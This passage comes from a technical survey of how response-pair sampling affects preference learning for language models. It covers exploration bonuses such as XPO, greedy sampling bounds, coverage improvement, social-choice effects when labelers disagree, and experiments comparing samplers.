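With two responses, coverability is at most 2, since $\mu$ can give each a probability of one half. A method whose label requirements depend on coverability would therefore need few labels to find the good response, even if the reference policy almost never produces it.

### Optimism and XPO

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually get such a guarantee through optimism, which means treating uncertain options as though they were as good as the data allow. Trying such an option either earns the learner reward or shows that the option is worse than assumed. Earlier optimistic methods for RLHF either worked only for simple models or required computations that were infeasible for language models. Xie and colleagues propose Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), which needs only one extra term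 in the DPO loss.

In each round, XPO draws one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy. A labeler compares them and the pair joins the dataset. The next policy minimizes

$$\sum_{i} -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\pi(x_i, y_{w,i}) - \hat r_\pi(x_i, y_{l,i})\big) \;+\; \alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde y_i \mid x_i)$$

over all the pairs so far. The left-hand sum is the DPO loss. The right-hand sum is the exploration bonus, and it makes the policy less likely to repeat responses that came from the reference. Probabilities have to sum to one, so other responses become more likely.

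This counts as optimism because the true reward equals the optimal policy's implicit reward plus $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is also the highest value of $J$ that any policy can reach on prompt $x$. For a given set of rewards, lowering the implicit reward of reference responses therefore means assuming that a higher $J$ is possible. In the two-response example, the DPO loss is flat as long as every pair contains only the ordinary response, so only the bonus affects the policy, pushing it toward the good response. If labelers disliked the new response, the DPO loss would push the policy back.

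The method draws the second response from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues say that if both responses come from the current policy, the algorithm can fail to explore when $\beta$ is small, even if the reference has good coverage. This is plausibly because a policy that has moved almost entirely to a new response will draw it twice, so the label can't show whether it beats the old one. Their theory also allows the second response to come from another fixed sampler, or from a policy chosen at random from all the earlier ones.

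Their main theorem bounds the shortfall of the best policy found in $T$ rounds. Ignoring logarithmic factors in $T$, it is at most of order

$$(V + R)\, e^{2R} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}} \log |\Pi|}{T}}$$

where $R$ is the range of the rewards, $V$ limits the size of the implicit rewards, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, one of which has to be optimal. The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ has gone. The theorem assumes that training finds the policy with the lowest loss, however, and the bonus makes the loss non-convex. Xie and colleagues expect the optimization to get harder as $\beta$ approaches zero, which is where XPO has the greatest theoretical advantage.

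Two other groups published similar bonuses at about the same time. According to Xie and colleagues, one gave no bound on the number of labels, and the other's bound covered only linear models and still grew exponentially with $1/\beta$.

It is unclear how much the bonus helps in practice. Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with and without it. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, the model scored 29.4 with the bonus (XPO) and 27.3 without it (iterative DPO). On Arena-Hard, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. They warn that changing the random seed alone can move win rates by 3 or 4 points, so these differences of about 2 points are weak evidence.

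### A case for sampling without a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, give the main theoretical argument that bonuses are unnecessary. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ by which the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$. So does its average, $Z(x)$. Dividing one by the other gives

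$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}$$

for every policy that is optimal for some reward in this range. The KL penalty thus rules out an optimal policy built on responses that the reference never gives. At $\beta = 0.1$, a response that the optimal policy gives half the time must make up at least one in 44,000 responses from the reference. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no such limit, because the best policy there may always choose an action that the starting policy never takes.

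Their algorithm draws one response from the current policy and one from the reference, fits a reward model to all the labels, and switches to the policy that is optimal for the estimated reward. They call this greedy because it uses the estimate as it stands, with no bonus. They prove that with high probability

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le O\big(e^{1/\beta}\; d\, \log(N T/\delta)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of candidate reward functions, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, and $d$ is the Eluder dimension, which measures how often a new pair can surprise a learner who has fitted all the earlier ones. A version of the theorem drops the Bradley-Terry model and has the same logarithmic rate.

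The logarithm comes from the KL penalty, which makes the shortfall near the optimum depend on the squared error of the estimated reward. Squared errors shrink roughly like $1/t$ as labels accumulate, and the sum of $1/t$ over $T$ rounds is about $\log T$. This argument needs the errors to be small on the responses a near-optimal policy would give, but the labeled responses come partly from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues use the ratio bound to convert error on the labeled responses into error on the near-optimal policy's responses, which introduces the factor $e^{1/\beta}$.

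At $\beta = 0.1$ that factor is about 22,000. A policy that stayed at the reference would have a regret of at most $T$, because rewards between 0 and 1 limit its shortfall to 1 per round. With $d = 1$, a million candidate reward functions and a 5% chance of failure, the greedy bound improves on this only after about 670,000 labels, even if the constant hidden in the $O$ is 1. If the rewards have a range of 3, as in the programming example, the factor is $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion.

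Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor is necessary. The two-response example suggests that something like it is necessary, at least if the learner treats responses it has never seen as ordinary. Such a learner stays at the reference policy until the good response appears. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a good response of probability 1 in 100,000, it loses 0.020 per round for about 50,000 rounds, a total regret of about 1,000. For even rarer responses, the total approaches $\beta e^{1/\beta}/2$, or about 1,100, but the loss in each round is tiny, so a large total regret here doesn't mean that any single policy is bad.

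The simulations do not test the difficult case, where $e^{1/\beta}$ is large. They used six actions and $\beta = 1$, so $e^{1/\beta}$ was only about 2.7. Greedy sampling and optimistic methods had similar regret, though greedy sampling was slightly worse over time.

The online theorem also covers a different sampler from the usual online DPO baseline, which draws both responses from the current policy. It is closer to XPO without the bonus. For a single round of vanilla pairs from the reference, which is the setting of the original DPO paper, another of their theorems does apply. To get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, that theorem requires about

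$$\frac{6}{\beta}\, e^{2/\beta + 1}\, \frac{\log(N/\delta)}{\epsilon}$$

labels. The dependence on $\epsilon$ is good, since halving the error only doubles the number of labels. The part before the fraction is about 120 at $\beta = 1$ but 79 billion at $\beta = 0.1$. So Wu and colleagues show that vanilla sampling eventually learns quickly under a KL penalty, without showing that it does so with the amount of data that anyone collects.

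### Whether a policy improves its own coverage

All these bounds measure coverage once, at the start. But if the policy improves, its next responses should be closer to the optimal policy's, and the next labels should be more useful. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this feedback loop for ordinary iterative DPO. In this setup, both responses come from the current policy, there is no exploration bonus, and each round trains on a new batch of pairs while keeping the original reference policy in the loss.

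They assume that every response has known features and that policies have the form $\pi_\theta \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi}$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector. Their measure of coverage compares how much the features vary. It is the smallest $C$ for which the optimal policy's variance, in every direction, is at most $C$ times the sampling policy's. Let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage among policies whose parameters are within a distance $r$ of the optimum. It equals 1 at $r = 0$ and never exceeds $e^{2r}$. With $n$ pairs per batch, one round reduces the distance from $r_k$ to at most $r_{k+1}$, where

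$$r_{k+1}^2 = \frac{A\, C(r_k)}{n}$$

and $A$ collects the other constants. A smaller distance gives better coverage, which makes the next distance smaller still.

For example, take the worst case, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, with a starting distance of 5 and batches of $3{,}524\,A$ pairs:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage $C$ | Distance after, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22,026 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 148 | 0.21 |
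| 3 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 1.04 | 0.017 |

If the same four batches had all come from the reference policy, the formula would give a distance of 1.25. The improvement is large but depends on batch size. With fewer than $881\,A$ pairs, the bound after one round is above 5, so there is no guarantee that the process starts.

In general, Kim, Yun and colleagues find that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ with data from the reference takes about $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case, where $C$ is the initial coverage. On-policy sampling needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ batches, each of at least about $C$ pairs, until the ordinary statistical error dominates. Both methods therefore need extra labels at first to make up for poor coverage, but on-policy sampling avoids needing them again for every increase in precision. This fits with the result of Xie and colleagues, which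 concerns the wait before the first useful label.

The initial data requirement can still be exponential. In one of their worst cases, coverage grows like $e^R$, where $R$ is the largest allowed distance of the optimal parameters from the reference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards of ordinary size, $R$ is about 10 and coverage is again about 22,000. They point out that $C(r)$ may be much smaller than this worst case, possibly growing only polynomially with $r$. But with ten features, $\beta = 0.1$ and $R = 10$, the constant $A$ is at least 28 million before a logarithmic factor, so these formulas are not suitable for choosing a batch size.

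The theorem also assumes that the optimal policy's responses vary in every feature direction, and the bound gets worse as this variation shrinks. In the programming example with $\beta = 0.1$, nearly every answer from the optimal policy is type C, so its responses barely vary. As with XPO's optimization problem, the difficulty appears at small $\beta$, where good exploration matters most.

Kim, Yun and colleagues also recommend collecting more labels early and late in training than in the middle, because coverage is worst at the start and high precision matters at the end. They describe a sampler that draws half the pairs from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution. They compute this distribution before training using G-optimal design, which is classically equivalent to D-optimal design. The sampler takes only two rounds, and the number of labels it needs no longer depends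 on coverage. But computing the fixed distribution requires solving a design problem over the possible responses to every prompt, which is not feasible for a language model without further approximation.

### When one response is far better than another

Some of these guarantees also weaken as the range of rewards, $R$, grows. XPO's bound on the shortfall has a factor of $e^{2R}$, so the number of labels needed grows like $e^{4R}$. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, argue that this reflects a real weakness in the algorithms. Large reward gaps are common when a question has a single correct answer, since labelers then nearly always agree.

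The cause is the flat part of the sigmoid. An error in a predicted win rate corresponds to a reward error $1/\sigma'(\Delta)$ times as large, where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. This factor is about 5 for a gap of 1, 150 for 5 and 22,000 for 10. A weak opponent therefore makes it hard to tell good responses apart. Suppose two responses have rewards of 5 and 6, and the reference gives a response with a reward of 0. The two good responses beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so a labeler almost always makes the same choice. If the labeler compared them with each other, the better one would win 73% of the time. Measuring the difference between them by comparing each with the weak response takes over 200 times as many labels as comparing them directly.

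Drawing both responses from the current policy, as the default does, should produce labels that are more informative about how to improve an already good policy, because the two responses are usually closer in quality than when one comes from the reference. XPO and the greedy algorithm both sample from the reference. Chen and colleagues directly criticize that choice, and their experiments with the two samplers support the criticism. However, they do not recommend plain vanilla sampling, because they also consider passive exploration inadequate.

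Their method, SE-POPO, works in stages. In each stage, one response comes from the current policy and the other from a fixed sampler. The first stage uses the reference policy as the sampler, and each later stage uses the policy produced by the previous stage. The loss includes a bonus based on how often the policy is predicted to beat the sampler, whereas XPO's bonus is based on reward.

Even a poor sampler allows progress. If the best responses have a reward 5 higher than the sampler's, they beat it 99.3% of the time. A policy that comes within 10 percentage points of that win rate has a reward about 2.1 higher than the sampler's, assuming for simplicity that each policy's responses all have the same reward. This policy becomes the new sampler, leaving a gap of 2.9. Another stage with the same precision reduces the gap to about 1.2, small enough for the labels to be informative again. Chen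 and colleagues prove that when a response's reward is at most 1 higher than the sampler's, its remaining shortfall in reward is at most $20R$ times its shortfall in win rate, so the exponential disappears.

With about $R$ stages, SE-POPO needs on the order of

$$\frac{d\, R^7 \log N}{\epsilon^2}$$

labels, where $d$ is now the number of features and $N$ is again the number of candidate reward functions. At $R = 3$, $R^7$ is about 2,200 while $e^{4R}$ is about 160,000. At $R = 10$ they are ten million and $2 \times 10^{17}$. Neither comparison includes the other constants.

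The main version of the result assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features, though an appendix extends the analysis. The result also measures the shortfall in reward without the KL penalty, and requires $\beta$ to shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$. It therefore addresses a different problem from that of Wu and colleagues, who find that no bonus is needed when a fixed penalty keeps the optimal policy near the reference.

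In practice the differences were small. Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model for three rounds and tested it on new prompts from the same source, using the reward model from training as the judge. Iterative DPO won 72.4% of comparisons, XPO 73.0% and SE-POPO 73.3%. Both exploratory methods also produced responses about 4% longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that the exploration bonuses encourage this, because a policy can make the sampler's responses less likely by writing longer ones. Some of the apparent exploration may therefore be added length.

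### When prompts are drawn uniformly

The lower bound that Das and colleagues prove for their "Uniform Learner" concerns the sampling of prompts, so it is not a result about vanilla response pairs. After collecting its labels, the learner fits a reward model by maximum likelihood and then always gives the response with the highest estimated reward, which can leave a constant shortfall in reward.

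The proof uses $N$ prompts with two possible responses each. Reward is linear in two features. The feature difference between the better and worse response is $(1, 0)$ on every prompt but one, where it is $(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The true weights are $\alpha(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$, so the better response's reward is higher by $\alpha/2$ on every prompt.

If the learner has far fewer labels than prompts, it will probably never draw the exceptional one. Das and colleagues also make $\alpha$ large enough, at $2\log(N-1)$, that labelers will probably never choose a worse response. The labels then show only that the first feature is good. The maximum-likelihood weights, limited to the same length as the true ones, are $(\alpha, 0)$. On the exceptional prompt, these weights score the worse response $\alpha/2$ higher, so the policy chooses it. With 100,000 prompts and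 5,000 labels, this happens at least 90% of the time, and the policy loses 11.5 units of reward on that prompt.

Each prompt has only two responses, so choosing response pairs differently could not have prevented the mistake. Das and colleagues measure the failure by the worst prompt, but the loss averaged over all prompts is about 0.0001. The proof also requires fewer labels than prompts, so it does not show that the error would persist as labels accumulate.

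To fix this, their algorithm chooses the prompt as well as the two responses. It records which feature directions the labels have covered and selects the prompt and pair that the reward model is most uncertain about. In the example, it would soon pick the exceptional prompt, because only that prompt gives information about the second feature. With linear rewards and bounded features, the algorithm's shortfall on the worst prompt shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

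## Social choice theory: what is learned when labelers disagree

If one reward explains every label, the sampling distribution affects how fast a reward model learns but not what it eventually learns. In practice, labelers have different preferences, such as for short or thorough answers, and a dataset usually records which response won but not who chose it. No single reward can then match all the win rates, so the learned reward is a compromise that depends on the sampling distribution, and collecting more labels does not remove that dependence.

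*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but is not in the reward model's input. The labeler's identity is the obvious example. The labeler's instructions are another, since HH-RLHF mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness.

### From the loss to a voting rule

Let $p(a \succ b)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen labeler prefers response $a$ to response $b$, whatever the reason. Suppose that the sampler draws both responses independently from a distribution $q$, as vanilla sampling does, and that the reward model has a separate adjustable reward $r(a)$ for every response. The derivative of the average loss with respect to $r(a)$ is

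$$2\,q(a) \sum_b q(b)\,\big[\sigma(r(a) - r(b)) - p(a \succ b)\big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_b q(b)\, p(a \succ b) \;=\; \sum_b q(b)\, \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

The left side is the average win rate of $a$ against a random draw from $q$, counting a comparison of $a$ with itself as half a win. The right side depends on $a$ only through $r(a)$ and increases with it. A response with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher reward. The same argument applies to DPO, with the implicit reward in place of $r$.

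This kind of score is called a Borda count in social choice theory, the study of rules for combining people's preferences. A candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. Vanilla sampling leads to a weighted Borda count, in which beating a common response earns more points than beating a rare one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the connection for pairs picked uniformly at random from a finite list, with unlimited data and a small penalty on large rewards to guarantee a solution. If some responses are more common than others, the penalty must weight each response by its frequency, or it can change their ranking. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extended the result to DPO and to any distribution of responses.

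The exact ranking result does not hold for a neural network, because the network does not have a separate reward for every response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that each pair still counts in proportion to how often it appears, even if no Bradley-Terry model fits the data. The network therefore tends to make larger errors on pairs that the sampler rarely produces.

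### Three answers and two groups of labelers

Return to the programmer with the endless loop, and suppose now that the labelers disagree. Sixty percent want a quick fix and rank type A over B over C. Forty percent rank B over C over A. If everyone always follows their own ranking, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B always beats C. The difference between the average win rates of B and A is

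$$-0.1\,q(A) - 0.1\,q(B) + 0.4\,q(C) \;=\; 0.5\,q(C) - 0.1$$

B loses to A head to head but does much better than A against C. The fitted reward therefore puts B above A exactly when type C makes up more than 20% of the draws. The sampler decides the winner, although no labeler has changed their mind:

| | Vanilla sampling | Each type equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Share of draws: A, B, C | 70%, 25%, 5% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
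| Average win rate: A, B, C | 53%, 46%, 31% | 57%, 63%, 30% |
| Fitted reward: A, B, C | 0, −0.30, −0.96 | 0, 0.31, −1.24 |
| Policy after training, $\beta = 0.1$ | 98% type A | 88% type B |

Both columns use the same people, the same reference policy and unlimited labels. With equal chances, the reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. This error allows a better fit to the comparisons with C.

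*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues that RLHF can fail to choose the majority's favorite. Its example uses the same pattern of votes, with five people ranking three colors, and counts the colors equally. With the vanilla draws from the programming example, RLHF would have chosen the favorite.

But with vanilla sampling, the top-ranked type can also change from one round to the next. Suppose the reference policy gave type C 30% of the time. A reward model fitted to the first round of labels would rank B highest, and the trained policy would rarely give type C. If the second round used pairs from this new policy, nearly all the informative comparisons would be between A and B, and a reward model fitted to them alone would rank A highest.

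*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reports that many prominent deployments label each pair by majority vote and treat the disagreement as noise. In the example, majority voting would make A the winner under any sampler, because the majority preferences form a consistent order (A over B over C). But it removes the views of the 40% from the data and requires several labels per pair. Majority preferences can also be circular even when each person's are consistent, and then the winner again depends on the sampler.

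### Why comparisons cannot settle which answer is better

If the 60% who prefer A barely care and the 40% who prefer B care a great deal, B would give people more satisfaction on average, so a majority preference for A doesn't make it the right answer. Rankings don't show how much people care. Labelers who follow the Bradley-Terry model reveal a little more, since they choose more consistently when they value the two responses very differently, but once their labels are pooled, this isn't enough to determine which response gives more satisfaction on average.

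Suppose a third of labelers prefer response $x$ to response $y$ by a reward of 10, while the other two thirds prefer $y$ by 1.1. The first group picks $x$ almost every time and the second picks it a quarter of the time, so $x$ wins half of all comparisons. The labels look the same as if everyone were indifferent, even though the average reward of $x$ is 2.6 higher than that of $y$. Swapping $x$ and $y$ reverses this difference in average reward but leaves the win rate at 50%.

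Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average rewards, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove a version for two Bradley-Terry labelers, in which the error in the estimated average rewards can be arbitrarily large. These results apply to every sampler, so a better choice of response pairs cannot remove the problem.

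Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with uniformly drawn pairs, the ranking matches average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, and that distribution meets a mild condition. These assumptions are plausible when the deviations come from carelessness, but less so when they come from real differences of opinion, because a few responses usually cause most of the disagreement.

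Asking each labeler the same question more than once can reveal disagreement. If each labeler compared $x$ and $y$ twice, with independent choices, 37.5% would pick $x$ both times, compared with 25% if everyone were indifferent. The swapped population would give the same 37.5%, but with three labels each, 34% would pick $x$ every time and 28% would pick $y$ every time, which shows which side has the stronger preference. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies this approach for ranking models. It separates repeated comparisons in one context from comparisons in new contexts, which reveal only an average win rate. A practical difficulty is that people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

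Shirali and colleagues suggest having every type of labeler judge every pair and keeping only the unanimous labels. If each type follows its own Bradley-Terry model, the odds of unanimous agreement depend on the sum of the types' reward gaps, so the unanimous labels fit a single Bradley-Terry model exactly. The sampler then no longer affects which reward the model converges to. However, this method discards every comparison on which labelers disagree, and they prove that with more than three types, any consistent loss of this general form must discard those comparisons too.

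### How much average utility can be lost

If no method is certain to find the best policy, it matters how bad the result can be. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this by a method's distortion, which is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by that of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 2 means that people might get only half the average utility they could have had.

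They consider one prompt with a finite list of responses and unlimited labels. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(k(u(x) - u(y)))$. (They write $\beta$ for $k$, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.) The number $k$ measures how reliably people choose what they like. If someone picks their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time, $k$ is about 4.6. The bounds use the quantity

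$$D(k) = \frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

| Method | Distortion | At $k = 4.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one label per person, many responses | At least $D(k)$ | 2.34 |
| RLHF or DPO, no limit on KL | At most $D(k)^2$, and at least about $k$ for large $k$ | At most 5.5 |
| RLHF or DPO, limited KL | Can grow exponentially with $k$ | |
| RLHF, limited KL, dependent draws | Can be unlimited | |
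| Nash learning from human feedback | At most $D(k)$ | 2.34 |

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy within the same KL limit, instead of fitting a reward. Its guarantee holds for any sampler that gives every pair some chance of appearing. In the programming example, the NLHF policy would always choose type A if there were no KL limit.

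The exponential result for RLHF comes from a mismatch between the sampler and the reference policy. A small version of the construction has three responses, called popular, tolerable and niche. For 96% of people, their utilities are 1, 0.2 and 0. The other 4% give the niche response a utility of 1 and the other two 0. At $k = 4.6$, the niche response beats the popular one 4.9% of the time, while the tolerable response beats it only 4.4% of the time.

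If 98% of the sampler's draws are the popular response, these comparisons dominate, and the reward model ranks niche above tolerable. Now suppose the reference policy almost never gives the popular response and splits its probability between the other two. The KL limit prevents the trained policy from giving the popular response much more often, so it moves toward the niche response, which has an average utility of about 0.04, compared with 0.19 for the tolerable one.

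With vanilla pairs from the reference policy, nearly all the informative comparisons would be between tolerable and niche. Tolerable would win 69% of them and get the higher reward. This supports vanilla sampling, at least over training on someone else's dataset, where the responses may look nothing like the reference policy's, but it is only one example. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the sampler equals the reference policy. They know only that the lower bound from the case without a KL limit still applies.

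Average utility may also be the wrong goal. A policy can score well on average while serving one group badly. Maximizing the average gives extra influence to people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the optimal guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once, given that a chatbot with access to a user's settings or memory can answer different users differently.

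### Near-duplicate responses

A well-known weakness of the Borda count is that adding copies of one candidate can change which of the others wins. Suppose a response pool has five type A answers, four type B and one type C, and researchers pair them at random. Type C makes up 10% of the pool, so A ranks above B. If someone adds two light rewordings of the type C answer, its share rises to 25% and B moves ahead of A. The rewordings add no new information for the labelers, but they give B more opponents that it always beats.

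Procaccia and colleagues call a method robust to approximate clones if adding a copy of a response changes every fitted reward by an arbitrarily small amount, provided the copy is close enough to the original. They prove that the standard fit, which counts every response equally, is not robust. Their alternative weights each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset, and multiplies the loss on each pair by the weights of its two responses.

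For example, three responses at corners of a unit square have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a fourth response close to the third gives those two a combined weight of 0.42 and lowers the first two only to 0.34 and 0.24. The weighted fit is robust if people's rewards change gradually across the space and the dataset reflects the true win rates for every pair.

In a test with one prompt, "Describe Paris", GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and played three types of labeler, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, adding near-copies of answers changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. The weighted fit barely changed. The researchers say the test doesn't show how common the problem is.

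Vanilla sampling is less vulnerable to this problem in one respect, because it doesn't count distinct texts. Splitting type C into three wordings doesn't change its weight in the Borda count if their total probability is still 5%. But if near-identical training examples make the model give type C more often, that weight rises.

The weighted fit removes that dependence on which responses the model tends to produce by fixing in advance how much each region of the space counts. To do this, one has to choose a space and a distance. Procaccia and colleagues used a unit cube of text embeddings, most of which probably corresponds to nothing a model would write. With weights set this way, it is hard to explain to labelers what their votes are measuring.

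### What to compare a response with

With vanilla pairs, the reward measures how often people would prefer a response to the model's usual responses. This is a sensible measure for a developer who wants to improve a particular model without moving far from it, but it depends on that model. Two developers could hire the same labelers and get different rankings because their models initially tended to give different responses, and a reward model trained on one policy's pairs may not suit another policy.

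The ranking depends on whether the two responses in a pair are drawn independently, as well as on $q$. If they aren't, responses are compared against different mixtures of opponents, and the proof that fitted rewards follow average win rates no longer works. In the labeler example, an active method that skips pairs with predictable labels would drop every B-C comparison, because everyone prefers B. If it divided its labels equally between A-B and A-C, type C would make up 25% of the responses shown. This method would rank A first, whereas independent draws with the same share of C would rank B first.

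Best-and-worst-of-N also makes the draws dependent. So does the sampling that *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recommends, in which including one response makes similar responses less likely to appear. The paper argues that ordinary samples, even from several models, vary too little to teach a system how people's values differ. A more varied sampler can capture disagreement that vanilla sampling would miss entirely, but it can also change how the reward model resolves that disagreement. The unlimited distortion that Gölz and colleagues found for dependent draws is a worst case, so it does not show that any particular method of choosing pairs performs badly.

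Pairing a winner from a good model with a loser from a bad one avoids the inconsistency. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if winners and losers are drawn independently from two distributions, a Bradley-Terry model fits the data exactly, and a response's reward is the log of its probability under the winner distribution divided by its probability under the loser distribution. Delta learning approximates this setup. But we can't infer from the good fit whether people agree, because no one labeled the pairs.

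NLHF does not depend on $q$ in theory, but with limited data it still depends on the sampler because it needs a separate win rate for every pair of responses, including rare ones. Under Gölz and colleagues' bound, halving the probability of the rarest response roughly quadruples the number of labels needed for the same guarantee.

### Evidence from people's actual preferences

Shirali and colleagues used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys to test how often the sampling distribution affects how answer options rank. They estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and others valued each option, and calculated average win rates under different distributions of options. Changing the distribution could change the ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the probability away from a uniform distribution was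 enough to change the ranking.

These are real opinions, but nobody compared pairs, so the win rates come from a model of choice. A handful of survey options is also very different from the output of a language model. Moreover, a change in ranking can make little difference. In another example from the paper, doubling one response's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. But their average win rates differ by only about 0.1 percentage points before the change and less afterwards, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the reversal would change the ratio of their probabilities by about 5%.

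Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on human labels of real chatbot responses from HH-RLHF, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness labels and 25% for the model trained on both. Combining labels with different goals therefore affects what a reward model learns, but this experiment varied the training labels and did not isolate the effect of the response sampler.

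A direct test would have the same people label response pairs from two samplers, then compare the rewards learned from each set. Nobody appears to have published such a test for language-model responses. It would need many labels, because vanilla sampling gives imprecise reward estimates for rare responses, and in a small dataset that imprecision could be mistaken for a real change in the ranking.

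## Experiments that change how the pair is generated

Other ways of generating pairs can beat vanilla sampling for two reasons. They may draw responses from a better model, or they may change a model's distribution, for instance by favoring responses with a high implicit reward or by generating many responses and keeping two. Papers often report both effects as a single gain. Most of the experiments also use an oracle reward model instead of human labelers, so they don't fully show what would happen with people.

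### Separating the two effects

Shi and colleagues included enough baselines to tell the effects apart. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on prompts from the Safe-RLHF dataset and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a collection called Iterative-Prompt. Each experiment had 10,000 training prompts, 2,000 test prompts and three rounds of DPO. A reward model called FsfairX labeled all the pairs. It also judged the trained models, by how often their responses scored higher than the reference model's. After a shared first round, each method ran with three random seeds. The final win rates on the test prompts, with the spread across seeds, were:

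| Source of the two responses | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 73.3% ± 0.5 | 79.0% ± 0.9 |
| Both from the current policy | 78.3% ± 0.2 | 83.5% ± 0.9 |
| One from each | 78.7% ± 0.2 | 82.1% ± 1.3 |
| Shi and colleagues' tilted sampler | 80.7% ± 0.8 | 84.4% ± 1.7 |

Their headline result is a gain of 7.4 points on Safe-RLHF over "vanilla DPO", where "vanilla" means sampling pairs from the reference policy. Switching to the current policy, with no other change, gains 5.0 of those points, and the tilt adds the other 2.4. On Iterative-Prompt, the switch gains 4.5 points and the tilt adds only 0.9, which is within the spread across seeds. So if "vanilla" means two draws from the current policy, as it does for Feng and colleagues, the evidence against it here is a modest gain on Safe-RLHF and a gain on Iterative-Prompt that could be noise.

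The ranking of the methods also changed during training. After two rounds on Iterative-Prompt, drawing one response from each policy led the tilted sampler 80.3% to 77.7%, and it fell behind only in the third round.

It is also unclear how many tilted pairs the new sampler used. Shi and colleagues' formula gives a share of about 96% on Safe-RLHF and 61% on Iterative-Prompt, but they report 70% and 100%. They may have swapped the two reported values. If the Iterative-Prompt run did use only tilted pairs, it tested a setup that gave no stable advantage in their simulations.

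### Which model to sample from

Online DPO (Guo et al., 2024) uses another language model to label the response pairs generated during training, because asking people at every training step would cost too much, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024).

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, published the same year, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tried to find out why sampling from the current policy helps. They used IPO, a relative of DPO whose loss aims for a fixed gap between the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. The offline version trained on the pairs in an existing dataset. The online version sampled both responses from the current policy and labeled them with a preference model trained on that same dataset, so both versions started from the same human judgments.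 They evaluated the results with a separate "golden" preference model.

Online training did better on all four datasets when policies were compared at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The difference in peak performance was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. The offline version's training settings were chosen by a search, while the online version was hardly tuned, so tuning probably doesn't explain the result.

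Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations for the gap. Neither broader coverage in the online data nor lower quality in the offline responses convincingly accounted for it, and it persisted with larger policies and a different type of loss. Offline policies were better than online ones at identifying the preferred response in a fixed dataset, yet they generated worse responses. Offline training did improve when the data came from a policy close to the starting one, which is true of vanilla pairs from the reference policy but usually not of pairs in a downloaded dataset.

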